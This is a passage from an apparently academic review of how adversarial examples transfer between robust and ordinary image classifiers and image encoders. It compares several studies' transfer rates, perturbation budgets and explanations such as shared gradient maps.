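Results for individual pairs show that similar design also predicts transfer, but mainly when the training matches. DenseNet, EfficientNet and ViT each supplied a small source and a large receiver. When source and receiver had the same kind of training, the large network always did worst on examples from its own small relative. When the training differed, this happened in only three of six cases. For an ordinary receiver, an ordinary relative could even be a more effective source than a robust network. Examples from the ordinary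 DenseNet-121 cut the ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5% accuracy, while those from the robust DenseNet-121 cut it to 12.0%. MobileNet was an exception, since EfficientNet-B0 fooled the large MobileNetV3 more often than MobileNetV2 did. Awad and colleagues note that MobileNetV3 borrows elements from EfficientNet, so a family name is not always a good guide to design.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, used a much smaller budget. In their main test, untargeted PGD took ten steps of 1/255 under an L-infinity limit of 4/255, on 500 pictures that every network classified correctly. (They are not the group behind the 2026 benchmark discussed earlier.)

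A shared architecture does not guarantee transfer, which was weak between two ResNet-50s when only one was robust. Examples made on the ordinary model fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time, and those made on the robust model fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. Six attacks designed to transfer did little better, reaching at most 2.2% and 6.4% in the same two directions.

Transfer rates between four robust networks of different designs ranged from 1.4% to 13.6% and averaged 5.8%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues describe this as stronger transfer, but the average is almost the same as the 5.6% they call weak. The difference appears only after they divide each rate by PGD's success rate when it attacks the receiving network directly, using that network's own gradients. Direct attacks fool the robust networks only 14% to 42% of the time, so the average transfer rate becomes about 18% of what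 a direct attack achieves. The 5.6% doesn't change, because direct attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50 always work.

The raw transfer rate is what matters to an attacker, and by that measure, examples made on one robust network rarely fool another at this budget. Dividing by the direct rate better shows whether two networks share weak points. ResNet-50's examples fooled ConvNeXt-B 1.4% of the time, while ConvNeXt-B's fooled ResNet-50 6.8% of the time. After the division, the figures are 10% and 21%, so the asymmetry shrinks from a ratio of nearly five to about two but doesn't disappear.

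A second test gave a clearer result. It compared four systems that answer questions about pictures and differ only in their image encoders, which all have the same transformer design. At the same budget, examples made on the ordinary encoder changed a robust system's answer from right to wrong at most 0.6% of the time. Examples made on one robust encoder and tested on another did so 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, compared with 12.8% to 13.8% for direct attacks.

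To explain why robust networks share weaknesses, Wang, Zheng and colleagues reduce each network's loss gradient to a map of which pixel values matter. Each value gets the sign of its gradient, +1 or −1, if the gradient's magnitude exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The cosine between two networks' maps was near zero if either network was ordinary, and positive if both were robust. The robust networks' maps were concentrated on the main object in the picture. This cosine is also symmetric, so it can't explain why robust sources fool ordinary networks more often than ordinary sources fool robust ones. The researchers suggest that a robust source puts its perturbation in a few places that most networks use, while an ordinary source spreads it over many places that a robust network ignores.

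### When the perturbation is simply too large

Wang, Zheng and colleagues chose the small budget because they distrust untargeted results at 16/255. A perturbation that large can damage the content of a picture enough to make many networks fail, even if the networks share no specific weakness. In their tests at 16/255, PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary networks 6% of the time on average, while those made on a robust Swin transformer fooled four ordinary networks 79% of the time. Based on this contrast, they warn that the choice of source model can make an attack look far more transferable than it is.

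The warning is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't establish that distortion was the cause. Both sets of examples had the same size limit, so the size of the change alone can't explain a gap between 6% and 79%. The perturbations from the robust source may have obscured the objects, or they may have followed directions that all the networks share. Adding each perturbation to a different picture would help to separate these explanations, because plain distortion should still cause many errors, while a perturbation tailored to its own picture should lose most of its effect.

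This warning applies most to the study by Su and colleagues, whose main I-FGSM budget was 76/255. It also applies to Awad and colleagues' study, although the robust receivers lost only a quarter of their accuracy to attacks from ordinary sources under the same limit. It hardly applies to Springer and colleagues' study, where networks predicted a randomly chosen target 79% of the time, because ruining a picture would produce that prediction only about one time in a thousand.

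Budget and robustness together may also explain why two studies disagree about whether attacks from robust sources work better on robust or ordinary receivers. At 16/255, Awad and colleagues found that robust sources did more damage to robust receivers. In the tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues at the same budget, PGD examples from the robust Swin fooled other robust networks 20% to 55% of the time, less often than they fooled any ordinary network. The robust receivers in the first study were much less robust than those in the second. A direct PGD attack at 4/255 removed 78% of the first study's ResNet-50's accuracy, while a similar attack fooled the second study's robust ResNet-50 only 32% of the time. An attack at 16/255 far exceeds what the weaker networks can resist, so they may behave much like ordinary networks that share features with the source.

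### Fooling a network and choosing its answer

Most of this evidence is about whether attacks fool a classifier. Awad and colleagues do not record the wrong class. Wang, Zheng and colleagues record only how often targeted attacks produce the target class, as do Springer and colleagues. None of them counts how often classifiers agree on a wrong class other than the target.

Hit rates still set a lower limit on agreement. If the attack drives the source to its target on nearly every picture, as 300 steps normally do, then nearly every hit is a mistake both networks share. The receiving network can't be wrong on more than all of the pictures, so the shared fraction of its errors must be at least about the hit rate. For VGG-16 and the source trained at 0.1, that fraction is at least 79%, setting aside any errors VGG-16 would have made anyway. With the ordinary source, the lower limit is only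 40%, though the true fraction could be much higher. For CLIP, it is at least 27% with the source trained at 1. Slight robustness in the source therefore makes some networks agree with it often about the wrong class, even when their design and training differ from the source's.

Models also agree on the wrong class when they share a classifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked eight purifiers, programs that try to remove a perturbation from a picture before a network classifies it. They made the examples through a ninth purifier and placed the same ordinary ResNet-50 behind all nine. Targeted examples with a budget of 16/255 reached their target 62% to 97% of the time, depending on the purifier. Targeted PGD examples made on the ordinary ResNet-50 with the same budget never reached their target on three other ordinary networks. The purifier result is weak evidence about transfer between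 separately trained networks, because the same network chose the class every time.

Liu and colleagues' three ResNets, which share a design, fooled one another no more reliably than other networks did, but they agreed on the wrong class more often. Springer and colleagues found that targeted attacks computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 seldom made its revised version predict the target class. The results are compatible, because Liu and colleagues counted agreement on any wrong class in untargeted attacks, where networks with a similar design may have similar runner-up classes.

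The explanation for transfer between robust networks has the same gap. Awad and colleagues found that their robust DenseNet relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and background. An untargeted perturbation that disrupts the head and legs would remove evidence for "ostrich" from every network that uses them. It would not necessarily add evidence for any particular bird, so two robust networks could both misclassify the picture but give different answers.
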